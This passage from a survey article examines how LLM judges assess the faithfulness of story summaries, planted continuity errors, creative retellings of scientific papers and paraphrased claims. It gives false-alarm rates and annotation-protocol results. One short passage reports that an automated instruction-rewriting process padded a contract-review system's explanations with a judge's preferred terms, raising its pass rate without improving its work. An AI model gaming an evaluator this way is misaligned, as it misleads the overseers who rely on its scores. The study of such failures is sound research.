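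The researchers dropped the Mechanical Turk workers and compared three labelling protocols. In the first, three Upwork freelancers labelled every sentence, and a summary failed if at least two of them flagged the same sentence. In the second, three of the researchers labelled whole summaries and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a verdict. All three had initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries. In the third, GPT-4 wrote a list of possible inconsistencies for each summary, and three new freelancers responded to the list before giving their own verdict.

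The first protocol flagged 35 summaries as unfaithful, the second 43 and the third 65. To combine them, the researchers accepted every flag from the first two protocols and reviewed the flags from the third by hand. Under these expanded labels, 60 of the 96 summaries contained an error and 36 (37.5%) were faithful.

The freelancers who labelled single sentences agreed with one another almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, but found only 35 of the 60 flawed summaries. They agreed partly because they had overlooked the same flaws, although high agreement between annotators is usually taken as a sign of good labels.

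### How GPT-4 and Claude 3 judged the summaries

Subbiah and colleagues tested judges from 2024 against the expanded labels. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

| Judge | Summaries passed | Flawed summaries flagged (of 60) | Faithful summaries flagged (of 36) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 71% | 21 | 7 | 57.8% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 94% | 5 | 1 | 52.8% |
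| GPT-4, one claim at a time | 53% | 35 | 10 | 65.3% |
| Claude 3, asked directly | 95% | 5 | 0 | 54.2% |
| Claude 3, reasoning first | 90% | 9 | 1 | 56.1% |
| MiniCheck, a trained detector | 18% | 48 | 31 | 46.9% |

With simple prompts, both models were far too lenient. GPT-4 missed 39 of the 60 flawed summaries when asked directly, and 55 when it had to write a couple of sentences of reasoning first. With reasoning, it missed 16 of the 20 flawed summaries that human reviewers had caught under all three protocols, so many of the errors it missed were not subtle.

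In the third method, another model split each summary into claims, GPT-4 judged each claim separately, and a summary failed if GPT-4 rejected any of its claims. This caught many more errors, but it also flagged 10 of the 36 faithful summaries, or 28%. If each summary had ten claims and errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of about 3% per claim would be enough to produce that result. With only 36 faithful summaries, the true share wrongly flagged could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 44%.

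The choice of labels also changed how GPT-4 compared with people. On single claims, GPT-4 scored 67.1% against the first protocol's labels alone and the researchers scored 68.7%, so the model seemed as good as an expert. Against the expanded labels, GPT-4 scored 65.3% and the researchers scored 85.8%. Part of this gap is artificial, because every flag the researchers raised counts as correct in the expanded labels, so the researchers can't have any false alarms.

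Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, later tested GPT-4o-mini, a newer but small model, on StorySumm. They had the model extract the relationships between characters from each story several times, kept the relationships that recurred, and gave the judge the most relevant ones along with each claim. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human scores, compared with 0.30 when it received no relationships. When the model extracted the relationships only once, the correlation fell to 0.21, so an unreliable list of relationships may be worse than none.

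With 96 summaries, a difference of 0.1 between two correlations could easily be due to chance. A correlation also doesn't measure how strict a judge is. The table's figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3 are therefore mainly useful as a historical record, and they don't show whether current models are still too lenient with summaries of fiction.

### How invented inconsistencies persuaded annotators

The third protocol asked GPT-4 for several possible inconsistencies in every summary, including those that had none. In one story, a woman called Hope steals the identities of dead girls because of a curse. GPT-4 suggested three inconsistencies in the summary of this story, all of them wrong. The freelancers rejected two but accepted the third, which was that the summary wrongly called Hope a victim of Margaret Scott's curse. Hope is a victim, since she says that Margaret "cursed me to this life", but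 the objection sounds reasonable because Margaret also curses Hope's father.

The other two protocols found no error in 42 of the summaries. The freelancers who read GPT-4's suggestions flagged 21 of those 42, but the researchers upheld only six of the flags on review. These freelancers had therefore wrongly flagged 15 of the 36 faithful summaries, or 42%. GPT-4 wrongly flagged only 28% when it judged single claims by itself.

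The researchers may have been a little too ready to reject these flags, because they had already read the same summaries and found nothing. Even so, the case of Hope shows why a wrong flag can be persuasive. GPT-4 drew a plausible but wrong conclusion from a real detail, and a reader had to remember another line of the story to reject it.

GPT-4's lists still helped the freelancers catch 50 of the 60 flawed summaries, more than either of the other groups. In one of the six cases that only they found, the summary had one man both reject and insult the main character, but in the story the man's husband insults her. Subbiah and colleagues recommend making this kind of list and then checking each flag when finding every error matters, and labelling sentence by sentence when avoiding false alarms matters more.

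### Rewriting a claim instead of labelling it

Some disagreements remain even when every reader has understood the story. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied why people disagree about the 568 sentences in StorySumm's summaries. The title refers to the film *Inception*, whose main character spins a top to find out whether he is dreaming. The top falls only if he is awake. The film ends before the audience sees whether it falls, so a summary that says the top is about to fall picks an ending that the film leaves open.

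Two of the researchers read the annotators' explanations and found four sources of ambiguity. A summary may use a word whose meaning only partly overlaps with the story's wording. It may assume a small detail that the author left out, or skip a step that explains why something happened. Or it may state what the author only implied, as with the aliens. Vague or misleading wording was the most common source and stating what was implied was the least common, so most of the ambiguity came from careless summarising rather than from gaps the authors left deliberately.

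Annotators disagree about as often over summaries written by people as over those written by models. Three annotators gave the same verdict on 76% of claims in summaries written by graduate students and 73% of claims in summaries written by models, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of the claims labelled unfaithful in StorySumm were also ambiguous in one of these four ways, so some of the misses counted against GPT-4 and Claude 3 may be defensible readings.

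The researchers proposed having a model rewrite such claims instead of forcing them into two categories. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the story and a claim, and told it to fix anything ambiguous or repeat the claim unchanged if nothing needed fixing. The claim about aliens, for example, becomes one about strange figures. The edit shows what was wrong with the original wording, and the number of changed words roughly measures how serious the problem was.

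To test this, annotators saw either the original or the rewritten version of a claim and decided whether the story supported it. All three annotators agreed on 36% of the originals and 57% of the rewrites. A majority considered 20% of the originals faithful, compared with 89% of the rewrites. When the annotators saw both versions, they preferred the rewrite 77% of the time.

The percentages correspond to 16 of 44 originals and 27 of 47 rewrites, so the sample was small. Agreement on the originals was low because the test included only claims that Claude had decided to change. Most annotators had already rejected most of the originals, so some of the improvement probably came from correcting plain mistakes rather than removing ambiguity. Even after rewriting, at least one annotator dissented on 43% of the claims. The researchers attribute some of the disagreement in all their tests to annotator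 error.

Rewriting worked less well for detecting ambiguous claims. The researchers counted every claim that Claude changed as ambiguous and compared the result with their own labels. Balanced accuracy was 69%, slightly better than the 66% Claude reached when simply asked, with examples, whether a claim was objective. On a second measure, which falls more when a method flags many sound claims, rewriting did worse than asking. Claude thus seems to have rewritten many claims that were already clear. That is acceptable in editing if the new wording is accurate, but on a leaderboard each unnecessary rewrite would count as a false alarm.

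### Contradictions planted in stories

A judge can also check a story against itself. The source is then the rest of the story, and the judge looks for a statement that conflicts with it. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, define such a continuity error formally. If F is the set of all statements that hold in the story and φ is one of them, then φ is a continuity error when

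F \ {φ} ⟹ ¬φ

which means that everything else in the story implies that φ is false.

A fuller version of the definition adds the reader's general knowledge, except where the story gives a reason to set it aside. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film investigating his last words. This is a contradiction only to someone who knows that nobody hears the last words of a person who dies alone. A judge of plots therefore needs outside knowledge, which a judge of news summaries may be instructed to ignore. It also has to recognize when that knowledge doesn't apply, as with talking animals in fairy tales.

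Ahuja and colleagues built a benchmark called Flawed Fictions by planting contradictions in old short stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library. A model divided each story into three acts and listed facts established in the first act. It then rated how much each fact mattered to the later plot. The researchers kept the moderately important facts, because changing a trivial fact might have no effect and changing a central one could ruin the story.

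Next, a model rewrote the whole story as if the chosen fact were false. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so the later acts contradicted the first. In one of the resulting stories, refugees walk along a road on a late October afternoon but further on trudge through morning mist under blooming branches.

Some of these edits don't produce a real contradiction, so the researchers filtered the stories twice. They showed a model the changed lines and kept a story only if the model found a contradiction in at least four of five attempts. Then at least three people checked each remaining story, and a majority had to agree that the error was real. About 70% passed this second check. The benchmark has 414 stories averaging about 730 words, 207 with a planted contradiction and 207 unaltered. A second set has 200 stories averaging about 2,700 words.

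### False alarms on unaltered stories

Ahuja and colleagues report each judge's accuracy and recall. Half of the shorter stories are unaltered, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and the false-alarm rates can be calculated as they were for VeriGray. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an accuracy of 76% and a recall of 83%, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − (2 × 0.76 − 0.83) = 31%. The table shows the results for other judges. The calculations for the longer stories account for the split of 97 altered and 103 unaltered stories. All the derived rates could be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding.

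| Judge | Short: altered stories flagged | Short: unaltered stories flagged | Long: altered stories flagged | Long: unaltered stories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, medium effort | 42% | 2% | 29% | 9% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 17% | 7% | 16% | 12% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 37% | 13% | 37% | 26% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 57% | 31% | 84% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 31% | 72% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 31% | 77% | 64% |
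| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 63% | 15% | 49% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 56% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 87% | 41% | 81% | 71% |
| People | 64% | 12% | not tested | not tested |

The human readers were nine undergraduates studying English, who read 50 of the shorter stories. Their accuracy was 76%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but they missed more contradictions and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Ahuja and colleagues found that people mostly failed by overlooking a detail, whereas the models often misinterpreted details they had identified.

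Many of these misreadings concern lying. In one unaltered story, a merchant promises a poor woman as much food as she can carry in exchange for a pearl, then never keeps his promise. GPT-4o flagged the broken promise as a contradiction, but the merchant was cheating her. In another story, a talking dog returns after its death to save its master in court. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged the resurrection as unexplained, although the talking dog already shows that magic is possible in the story.

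Other false alarms came from errors in tracking characters or time. In one story, a widow loses seven sons to an evil spirit and lives with her daughter and one remaining young son. The boy grows up by the end, and GPT-4o flagged the story because it had counted all the sons as dead.

A judge can also reach the right verdict by misreading a story. In a Norwegian tale, a traveller's white bear chases trolls out of a cottage. A year later, a troll asks Halvor, who owns the cottage, whether he still has his big cat, and Halvor answers that it is at home with seven kittens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged this as an error because the bear belonged to the traveller, missing that Halvor was bluffing. The researchers had planted a real contradiction elsewhere in the story, so the verdict that the story was inconsistent counted as correct.

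To catch such cases, Ahuja and colleagues also asked for the sentences that contained the contradiction. Of the shorter altered stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 83% and pointed to a correct passage in 64%. o3-mini at high effort flagged 57% and pointed to a correct passage in 25%, so it picked the wrong passage in more than half of the stories it flagged.

Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors that the original writers had made. When people reviewed flags on unaltered stories, a majority upheld 8 of 37 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4 of 17 from o3-mini, 3 of 37 from GPT-4o and 2 of 54 from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers removed those stories before calculating the final scores. Most of the flags were still wrong, whereas the review by Selvam and Ghosh looked at 25 apparent false alarms and did not confirm that any of them were false. Like the freelancers in the StorySumm study, the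 reviewers had seen the error that the model proposed, so some of the flags they upheld may be wrong too.

The unaltered stories are old, so a model might judge some of them consistent because they were in its training data. To avoid this, Ahuja and colleagues also tested consistent stories that a model had edited. In one version, GPT-4o added context that was supposed to explain away each planted contradiction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did much worse on this version, which might mean that they flag an oddity even when the story explains it. But nobody checked whether the added explanations worked, so some of the contradictions they flagged may have been real.

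### Story length and reasoning effort

Almost every judge got worse as the stories got longer. On the longer set, o1 was the most accurate at 61%, and most of the others had accuracy close to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false-alarm rate rose from 31% to 64%, while it caught slightly fewer of the contradictions.

A judge has many more chances to find a spurious conflict in a longer story. A contradiction involves at least two sentences, and a story with n sentences has n(n − 1) / 2 pairs. A story of 50 sentences has 1,225 pairs, and one of 200 sentences has 19,900, about sixteen times as many. A judge that misreads the same small fraction of pairs in both stories would raise far more false alarms on the longer one.

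The two sets differ in more than length. The longer stories are all fairy tales from another collection, and a single researcher verified two thirds of the planted errors. But 13 of the 14 models tested also did significantly worse on longer stories within the shorter set, although the correlations were weak, between about −0.1 and −0.2.

More reasoning had no consistent effect. Raising o1's reasoning effort from low to high changed its accuracy from 71% to 69% and left its false-alarm rate at about 2%. On the shorter stories, the same change in o3-mini raised the share of contradictions it caught from 17% to 57%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 7% to 31%. On the longer stories, o3-mini at high effort flagged 92% of the unaltered stories and found the right passage in only 6% of the altered ones.

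Ahuja and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often identify a suspected error early and keep producing arguments for it. If that is the cause, extra effort gives a judge more time to find suspected errors without making it better at rejecting the mistaken ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an exception. With extended thinking, its false-alarm rate on the shorter stories fell from 56% to 41%, and it still caught almost the same share of contradictions.

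### A second model that checks the flags

The researchers also added a verifier, a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that only judged whether a reported contradiction was real. If the verifier rejected a report, the first model tried again, up to five times in all, until the verifier accepted a report or the first model found no error.

On the shorter stories, the verifier cut false alarms from 31% to 15% but also cut the share of contradictions caught from 83% to 63%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 76% to 74%. On the longer stories, where false alarms were the bigger problem, accuracy rose from 56% to 60%.

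Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common contradictions are. Suppose 5 of 100 short stories contain one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone would catch about four and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 95. With the verifier, it would catch about three and wrongly flag about 14. An editor would probably accept one more miss to avoid reading 15 false reports. The retries may keep the false-alarm rate higher than necessary, since each one gives the first model another chance to report a nonexistent error that the verifier fails to reject.

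*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark for interactive stories, uses a similar design. It prompts a second judge not to assume that the first was right, and to overturn a flag that rests only on a missing connecting detail or on a character planning to break a rule without having broken it. The instruction about missing details would rule out many objections to gaps that an author left for the reader to fill.

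Ahuja and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier to look for continuity errors in text written by models. The judge flagged 31% of 200 original fairy tales and at least 45% of each model's summaries of them. It also flagged 14% of the shorter original stories and between 27% and 53% of the versions that models had rewritten in modern settings. The human-written fairy tales probably contain few real contradictions, so much of the 45% for the best summaries is likely to be false alarms.

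Some of the flags on summaries were right, and they caught a kind of error that a check against the source could miss. In one tale, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A summary left out the brothers, so it said that the dragon fell asleep for a year and that he chased the prince, but not that he woke up. The original supports both statements, so a judge that checks one claim at a time would pass them. It would have to read the summary as a whole to notice the inconsistency.

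### Training a model to find planted contradictions

None of these models is current, and newer ones may do better. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, later trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on the Flawed Fictions stories, rewarding it for each correct verdict. Its accuracy on stories held out from training rose from 57% to 89%, compared with 76% for people.

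The model may have learned to recognise planted edits without learning to follow a plot. GPT-4-turbo wrote the altered sentences, and the surrounding prose is often more than a century old, so the model could have spotted the edits by their style. After training, its answers shrank from about 400 tokens to 115. One variant of the method reached 85% with an average of eight tokens per story, too few for much comparison of events. The held-out set had only about 62 stories. A test on contradictions that human writers made by accident would show how much of the skill carries over.

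Without such training, small models struggle even with simple stories. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) reports that language models, especially those with seven or eight billion parameters, had trouble separating coherent short narratives from incoherent ones. The models also did not consistently rate the coherent stories higher.

### Checking stories of several thousand words

Models now write much longer stories than these, and researchers use judges to count the contradictions in them. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a benchmark of 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Its judge, ConStory-Checker, runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It uses separate prompts to check each story for five kinds of error: timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the fictional world, factual details, and style. It picks out suspicious passages,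 compares them in pairs, and keeps the pairs it classifies as contradictory. For each pair it keeps, it must quote both passages and explain the conflict.

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker reported 622 errors, and 550 of them matched planted ones, for a precision of 88% and a recall of 55%. It did worst on errors of style, catching 35% of them.

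Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found between 14% and 17% of the errors (the paper gives both figures). This is a weak standard of comparison because the novelists were probably reading quickly. They finished all 200 stories within two days, at a dollar per story.

The precision figure is also hard to apply elsewhere, because the test stories had an average of five planted errors each, while the checker reported only 0.09 errors per story in the benchmark stories GPT-5 wrote. The figure may also be too low, since some of the 72 reports that matched no planted error may be real mistakes by the model that wrote the test stories. The test had no error-free stories, so it can't give a false-alarm rate like the ones for Flawed Fictions.

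At least one of the sample errors printed in *Lost in Stories* doesn't look like a contradiction. A man goes to the cinema one day, and the next morning he tells his colleagues about last night's film and how crowded the evening show was.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the more general limit that the checker can't distinguish a mistake from a surprise ending or from information that an author withholds on purpose. Its instructions make such confusion likely, because they direct the judge to look for important items that appear without introduction, mysteries that are never mentioned again, and characters who behave unlike themselves. A thriller may contain all of these by design. The researchers also treat the earlier part of a story as true and check the later part against it. If a novel's narrator turns out to have lied from the first page, the later part is the true one, and the checker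 would probably report the narrator's confession as a contradiction.

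## Judging creative retellings and paraphrases of factual sources

A scientific paper has definite findings that a retelling can get right or wrong. But a writer who retells the paper for a general audience can't keep its wording, and usually adds things it doesn't contain. Suppose a paper reports that, in a 12-month trial of 400 adults with asthma, an inhaled bronchodilator reduced exacerbations by 30% compared with a placebo. The table shows five ways to depart from that sentence, and whether each would pass a literal rule that accepts only what the source states in the same or equivalent words.

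| Departure | Example | Would a literal rule flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Over a year, adults with asthma who inhaled the bronchodilator had 30% fewer exacerbations than those who inhaled a placebo. | No |
| Simplification | An inhaler cut asthma attacks by almost a third. | Perhaps, because "almost a third" is vaguer than 30% |
| Analogy | The drug works like a doorstop that keeps the airways from closing. | Yes |
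| Added context | In asthma, the airways swell and narrow, which makes it hard to breathe. | Yes |
| Invented fact | The patients also slept better. | Yes |

The literal rule flags the analogy and the added context along with the invented fact, although only the invented fact would mislead a reader.

But a judge can't pass every simplification or analogy. "The inhaler stops asthma attacks" is also a simplification, and it is false. Comparing the drug to a vaccine would wrongly suggest lasting protection. A judge has to work out what an analogy implies about the drug and check that implication. The doorstop analogy implies that the drug holds the airways open, which is what a bronchodilator does by definition.

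Careful human writers add a lot of context. For *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) had annotators compare 200 plain-language summaries, mostly of Cochrane medical reviews, with the reviews' scientific abstracts. The annotators classed 1,213 of the 2,740 sentences (44%) as explanations that introduced new content. For 796 of those, they found no matching sentence in the abstract. A literal judge that made no mistakes would therefore flag 29% of all sentences, or about four per summary. You and Guo assume that all these sentences are true, because the same researchers wrote both texts.

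Some of those flags would come from giving the judge too little of the source. About 42% of the explanations concerned methods or results, which the writers probably took from the full review. Another 44% gave background and 7% gave definitions, which a judge might not find even in the full review. The line between simplifying and adding is also uncertain, since the annotators' kappa on that question was only 0.43.

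In You and Guo's system, a trained classifier first sorts sentences into simplifications and explanations. The system then checks simplifications against the abstract alone, and explanations against the abstract plus passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. This would let the sentence about swollen airways pass, while the claim that the patients slept better would still lack support. It might not help with the doorstop analogy, since a textbook is unlikely to contain it.

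### Stories made from scientific papers

Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026), in *Hallucination or Creativity*, studied a system that turns scientific papers into stories for different audiences. One component plans the sections and another writes them. To compare versions of the system, the researchers devised StoryScore, a weighted sum of six measures that each run from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores on 76 stories before and after fine-tuning the underlying model, Qwen2.5, for the task.

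| Measure | Weight | What it captures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context recall | 0.3 | Share of the paper's distinct words that appear in the story | 0.390 | 0.472 |
| BERTScore | 0.2 | Similarity in meaning between story and paper | 0.780 | 0.815 |
| Prompt cleanliness | 0.2 | Absence of leaked instructions | 0.011 | 1.000 |
| Title coverage | 0.1 | Match with the planned section titles | 0.990 | 0.998 |
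| No redundancy | 0.1 | Absence of repeated phrases | 0.893 | 0.903 |
| No hallucination | 0.1 | Share of the people and organisations in the story that the paper also names | 0.957 | 0.925 |
| StoryScore | | Weighted sum | 0.560 | 0.787 |

Fine-tuning raised StoryScore by 0.227, and 0.198 of that came from prompt cleanliness, because the model stopped copying its instructions into the story. The hallucination measure got slightly worse. A higher StoryScore therefore doesn't mean that a story is more faithful to its paper. StoryScore also gives the most weight to keeping the paper's vocabulary, which the researchers acknowledge can penalise a story that simplifies heavily. They chose the weights by hand after reading some of the output.

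The hallucination measure checks only names, so it can't detect a false scientific claim. Argese and colleagues settled on it after trying several detectors that were more ambitious, including two prompted judges. Each judge received the full paper and the story and reported on the story's faithfulness, invented entities and wrong numbers.

The first judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, missed some fabrications, such as invented affiliations for researchers. It also flagged entities as invented when they appeared in both the story and the paper. The team considered it too unreliable to use.

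GPT-5.1 came closer to human judgment, but it flagged harmless added context only because the source didn't mention it. The study doesn't include the judge's instructions, so GPT-5.1 may just have been following a strict rule.

Detectors that didn't use a prompted judge had similar trouble. One treated every capitalised word as a possible fact and flagged "AI" when the paper had only "Artificial Intelligence". Another, MIRAGE, rewrites a passage several times and treats ideas that change or disappear as hallucinations. It repeatedly flagged analogies and explanations for non-experts.

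### Why no threshold fixed the hybrid detector

The researchers then combined several of these ideas in a hybrid detector. It picks out capitalised words, abbreviations and numbers from the story and retrieves the most similar sentences from the paper. It flags a term only if the term is missing from all of those sentences and their similarity to the story's sentence is below a threshold.

The detector made two errors on the same story, which was about HERMES, a system that marks out structures in medical images. It flagged the story's comparison of the system to Hermes, the swift messenger god of ancient Greece, though the researchers considered the analogy sound. It also failed to flag the story's description of the method as "flash memory (FM)-based segmentation", an invented technology. In the paper, FM stands for "foundation models", large models that people can adapt to many tasks.

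The analogy to a Greek god doesn't resemble anything in a paper on medical imaging, but the incorrect sentence about flash memory probably differs from a sentence in the paper by only a few words. Suppose their similarity scores are 0.3 and 0.8. The detector flags scores below a threshold, so any threshold high enough to catch the error would also flag the analogy.

The second error might have passed at any threshold. The detector would not have picked out "flash memory" as a term to check, because it is in lower case. It would have checked "FM", but that term would have passed if a retrieved sentence contained the abbreviation.

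Argese and colleagues compared the detectors by reading their output on a subset of the stories. They didn't label a set of sentences or count the errors, so they have no false-alarm rate for GPT-5.1 or any other detector. Their examples show that these failures occur, but not whether a different prompt would have made GPT-5.1 more tolerant.

Checkers show the same pattern of errors on larger datasets. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five checkers, including GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, on human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. For each claim, they measured the share of its two-word sequences that also occur in the source. All five checkers wrongly flagged supported claims more often when this overlap was low. When it was high, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers.

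This doesn't prove that the checkers were counting shared words, because a claim in new wording may also require more inference, and a small error in copied text is hard for anyone to spot. Still, a creative retelling shares little wording with its source, so it would probably draw more false alarms than an ordinary summary.

### Possible and definite hallucinations

If a judge has only two verdicts, it must treat a doubtful addition as either an error or no error at all. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, gave their judge a third option. They were training a small model at Meta to continue passages of text, and used the judge's verdicts as part of the reward. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, received the opening of a passage, the original continuation and the model's continuation. It had to choose one of three labels:

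| Label | When it applies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | The continuation fits known facts and the original, or differs only in plausible creative choices | 1 |
| Possible hallucination | It has minor, creative or uncertain content that may be inaccurate but isn't clearly false | 0.5 |
| Definite hallucination | It has a clear factual error, an impossible claim or a direct contradiction | 0 |

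The instructions direct the judge to use the original continuation as the main reference, along with general knowledge. It should ignore style, digressions and strange events if they are plausible. Minor invented terms and creative liberties count as possible hallucinations unless they contradict the original or known facts. Although the instructions refer to "story continuations", the passages came from a general training collection that also includes encyclopedia articles and scientific papers.

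Tan and colleagues tried stricter and more lenient prompts before choosing this one. In trials without a reference text, GPT-4o labelled 39.5% of 200 original continuations as definite hallucinations under the strictest prompt. Under a lenient prompt close to the final one, it labelled 2% as definite and 30% as possible hallucinations. Most of the originals were presumably written by people, so few are likely to be full of invented facts.

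This prompt suits story continuations better than retellings of papers. Under its rules, the doorstop analogy and the sentence about swollen airways would probably receive full marks. But the claim that the patients slept better is plausible and contradicts nothing, so the judge might label it only a possible hallucination, or not one at all. In a retelling of a clinical trial, an invented result is among the worst errors. A judge for retellings could use the same three labels, but it would need an instruction to treat any unsupported result as a definite hallucination.

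### When a paraphrase changes the verdict

Researchers can test whether wording alone affects a judge by paraphrasing a supported claim and comparing the verdicts on the two versions. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* with claims from scientific papers, using an image of a table or figure as the source for each claim. Every claim also had an altered image that refuted it, so the researchers could test the same wording against supporting and contradicting evidence.

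Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote each claim five times, to correct the grammar, improve the flow, match the style of a conference, impress reviewers, or sound more cautious. It also made two versions by inserting a single word, either a decorative one such as "noteworthy" or a hedge such as "approximately". All the prompts prohibited changes to the facts. Eleven open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, then judged each version ten times at temperature 1. Each model's estimated probability of support was the share of runs in which it answered "support", and its verdict counted as changed if this share crossed one half.

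The table gives the percentage of supported claims on which the verdict changed, in either direction, for five of the models.

| Judge | Grammar corrected | Written to impress reviewers | More cautious | One hedge added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.9% | 6.1% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.9% | 8.9% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 6.0% | 10.7% | 9.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 9.3% | 14.8% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
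| Qwen3-VL 2B | 10.9% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 11.4% |

Depending on the model and rewrite, between 2.4% and 15.4% of verdicts on supported claims changed. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, which Wu and colleagues don't report separately. Correcting a claim's grammar should alter it very little, so the percentage of verdicts that changed after grammar correction is a rough upper limit on this variation. When claims were rewritten to impress reviewers, that percentage was about three to six points higher.

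Overall accuracy changed little for most of the models. Each model's answers usually varied little across the ten runs, so a small change in the probability of support seldom changed the majority answer. But the probability did shift in a consistent direction. With the supporting image, Qwen3-VL 32B supported the original claims in 78% of runs on average, compared with 72% when the claims were more promotional and 83% when they were more cautious. More cautious wording also raised support when the image contradicted the claims, from 20% to 26%.

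Some of these rewrites changed the meaning, so a good judge should respond to them. "Approximately 46.6%" is easier to support than "46.6%", and a promotional version may overstate a result. When four researchers checked a sample, they found the meaning intact in 82% of their judgments overall, but in only 74.5% for the versions written to impress reviewers. Altered meanings could account for many of the changed verdicts, but they probably don't explain the whole effect of cautious wording. When Wu and colleagues removed rewrites with a hedge directly before a number or comparison, Qwen3-VL 8B's average increase in support on supported claims fell only from 6.2 to 5.5 percentage points.

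Two examples from Qwen3-VL 8B illustrate the difficulty. One original claim was that "there were more bacterial categories in clinical samples than cultures by media". The model judged this awkward sentence to be supported in none of its ten runs, but it judged a clearer and slightly more cautious version to be supported in nine. The new wording evidently helped it reach the right answer. In the other example, a rewrite changed the claim that a language model "excelled" at writing to one that it "attains peak performance", and the number of runs that judged the claim supported fell from nine to none. The rewritten claim is arguably stronger, so the new verdict may have been correct.

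In other controlled tests, prompted judges were fairly robust to rewording. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) compared how much scores changed when people corrected flawed summaries with how much they changed after harmless paraphrases and simplifications. Some specially trained detectors changed their scores more for a harmless edit than for a real correction, while a prompted GPT-4o-mini responded mainly to the corrections. The study measured changes in scores, not verdicts, and the researchers warn that GPT-4, which made the harmless edits, may occasionally have introduced an error.

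*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a related test in which judges had to find the step where an AI system's work went wrong. Paraphrasing the reasoning at that step changed GPT-4.1's score from 174 to 178 correct out of 285, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 167 to 168. Both changes are well within the margin of error, although individual verdicts may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. People who want to test their own judge can use *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which includes a check that paraphrases a text and compares the judge's scores for the two versions.

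These tests cover only mild changes. Even the most promotional rewrite keeps the structure of a scientific claim, and none of the tests includes a finding retold as a story or an analogy. A judge that handles corrected grammar well could still flag the mention of Hermes in a creative retelling as inconsistent with the source.

### Correct reasoning that differs from the reference

The problem can be worse when the judge compares a text with a single reference answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) recorded failures from several months of automated contract reviews. In one case, an AI system and a human reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The system objected because the contractor couldn't control whether the target was met, and the reviewer objected because such a target belongs in another type of contract. An LLM judge compared the two explanations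 and failed the system's because it lacked a standard phrase.

Wahi counts this as rejecting a correct explanation over its wording. But the two explanations also give different reasons, so a judge asked only whether they matched could reasonably have answered no. If the purpose was to check whether the system's reasoning was sound, comparing its explanation with one reference was the wrong test. Wahi found no mechanical fix for this failure.

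The same sensitivity to wording also made the judge easy to exploit. An automated process was rewriting the system's instructions to raise its scores, and it began to surround every explanation with the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system had become no better at finding faulty clauses. The test sets were small, and Wahi doesn't give the counts behind these percentages.

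## How the wording and content of the prompt change verdicts

Rewording either the claim or the prompt can change a judge's verdict. A typical prompt contains the evidence, a rule for what counts as supported, and instructions for the form of the answer. Many also include worked examples or a list of error types. Developers often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the verdicts.

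The prompts that Tamber and colleagues compared included two that had the judge read a whole summary. One was designed for structured output and the other for step-by-step reasoning, and their wording also differed. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen 2.5 72B had a balanced accuracy of 67.4% with the first prompt and 75.3% with the second, while Llama 3.3 70B had 74.4% with the first and 73.2% with the second. The better prompt depended on the model. Because the prompts differed in more than one way, these figures can't show which difference helped Qwen. Experiments that change one part of the prompt at a time are more informative.

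### The rule for "supported"

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same items under three rules. The judges read answers to medical and scientific questions and decided whether each answer met a given criterion, such as telling the companion of an unconscious person to seek hospital care. As in factual consistency checking, the judge has to decide how directly a text must support a statement, although here the answer is not checked against a source.

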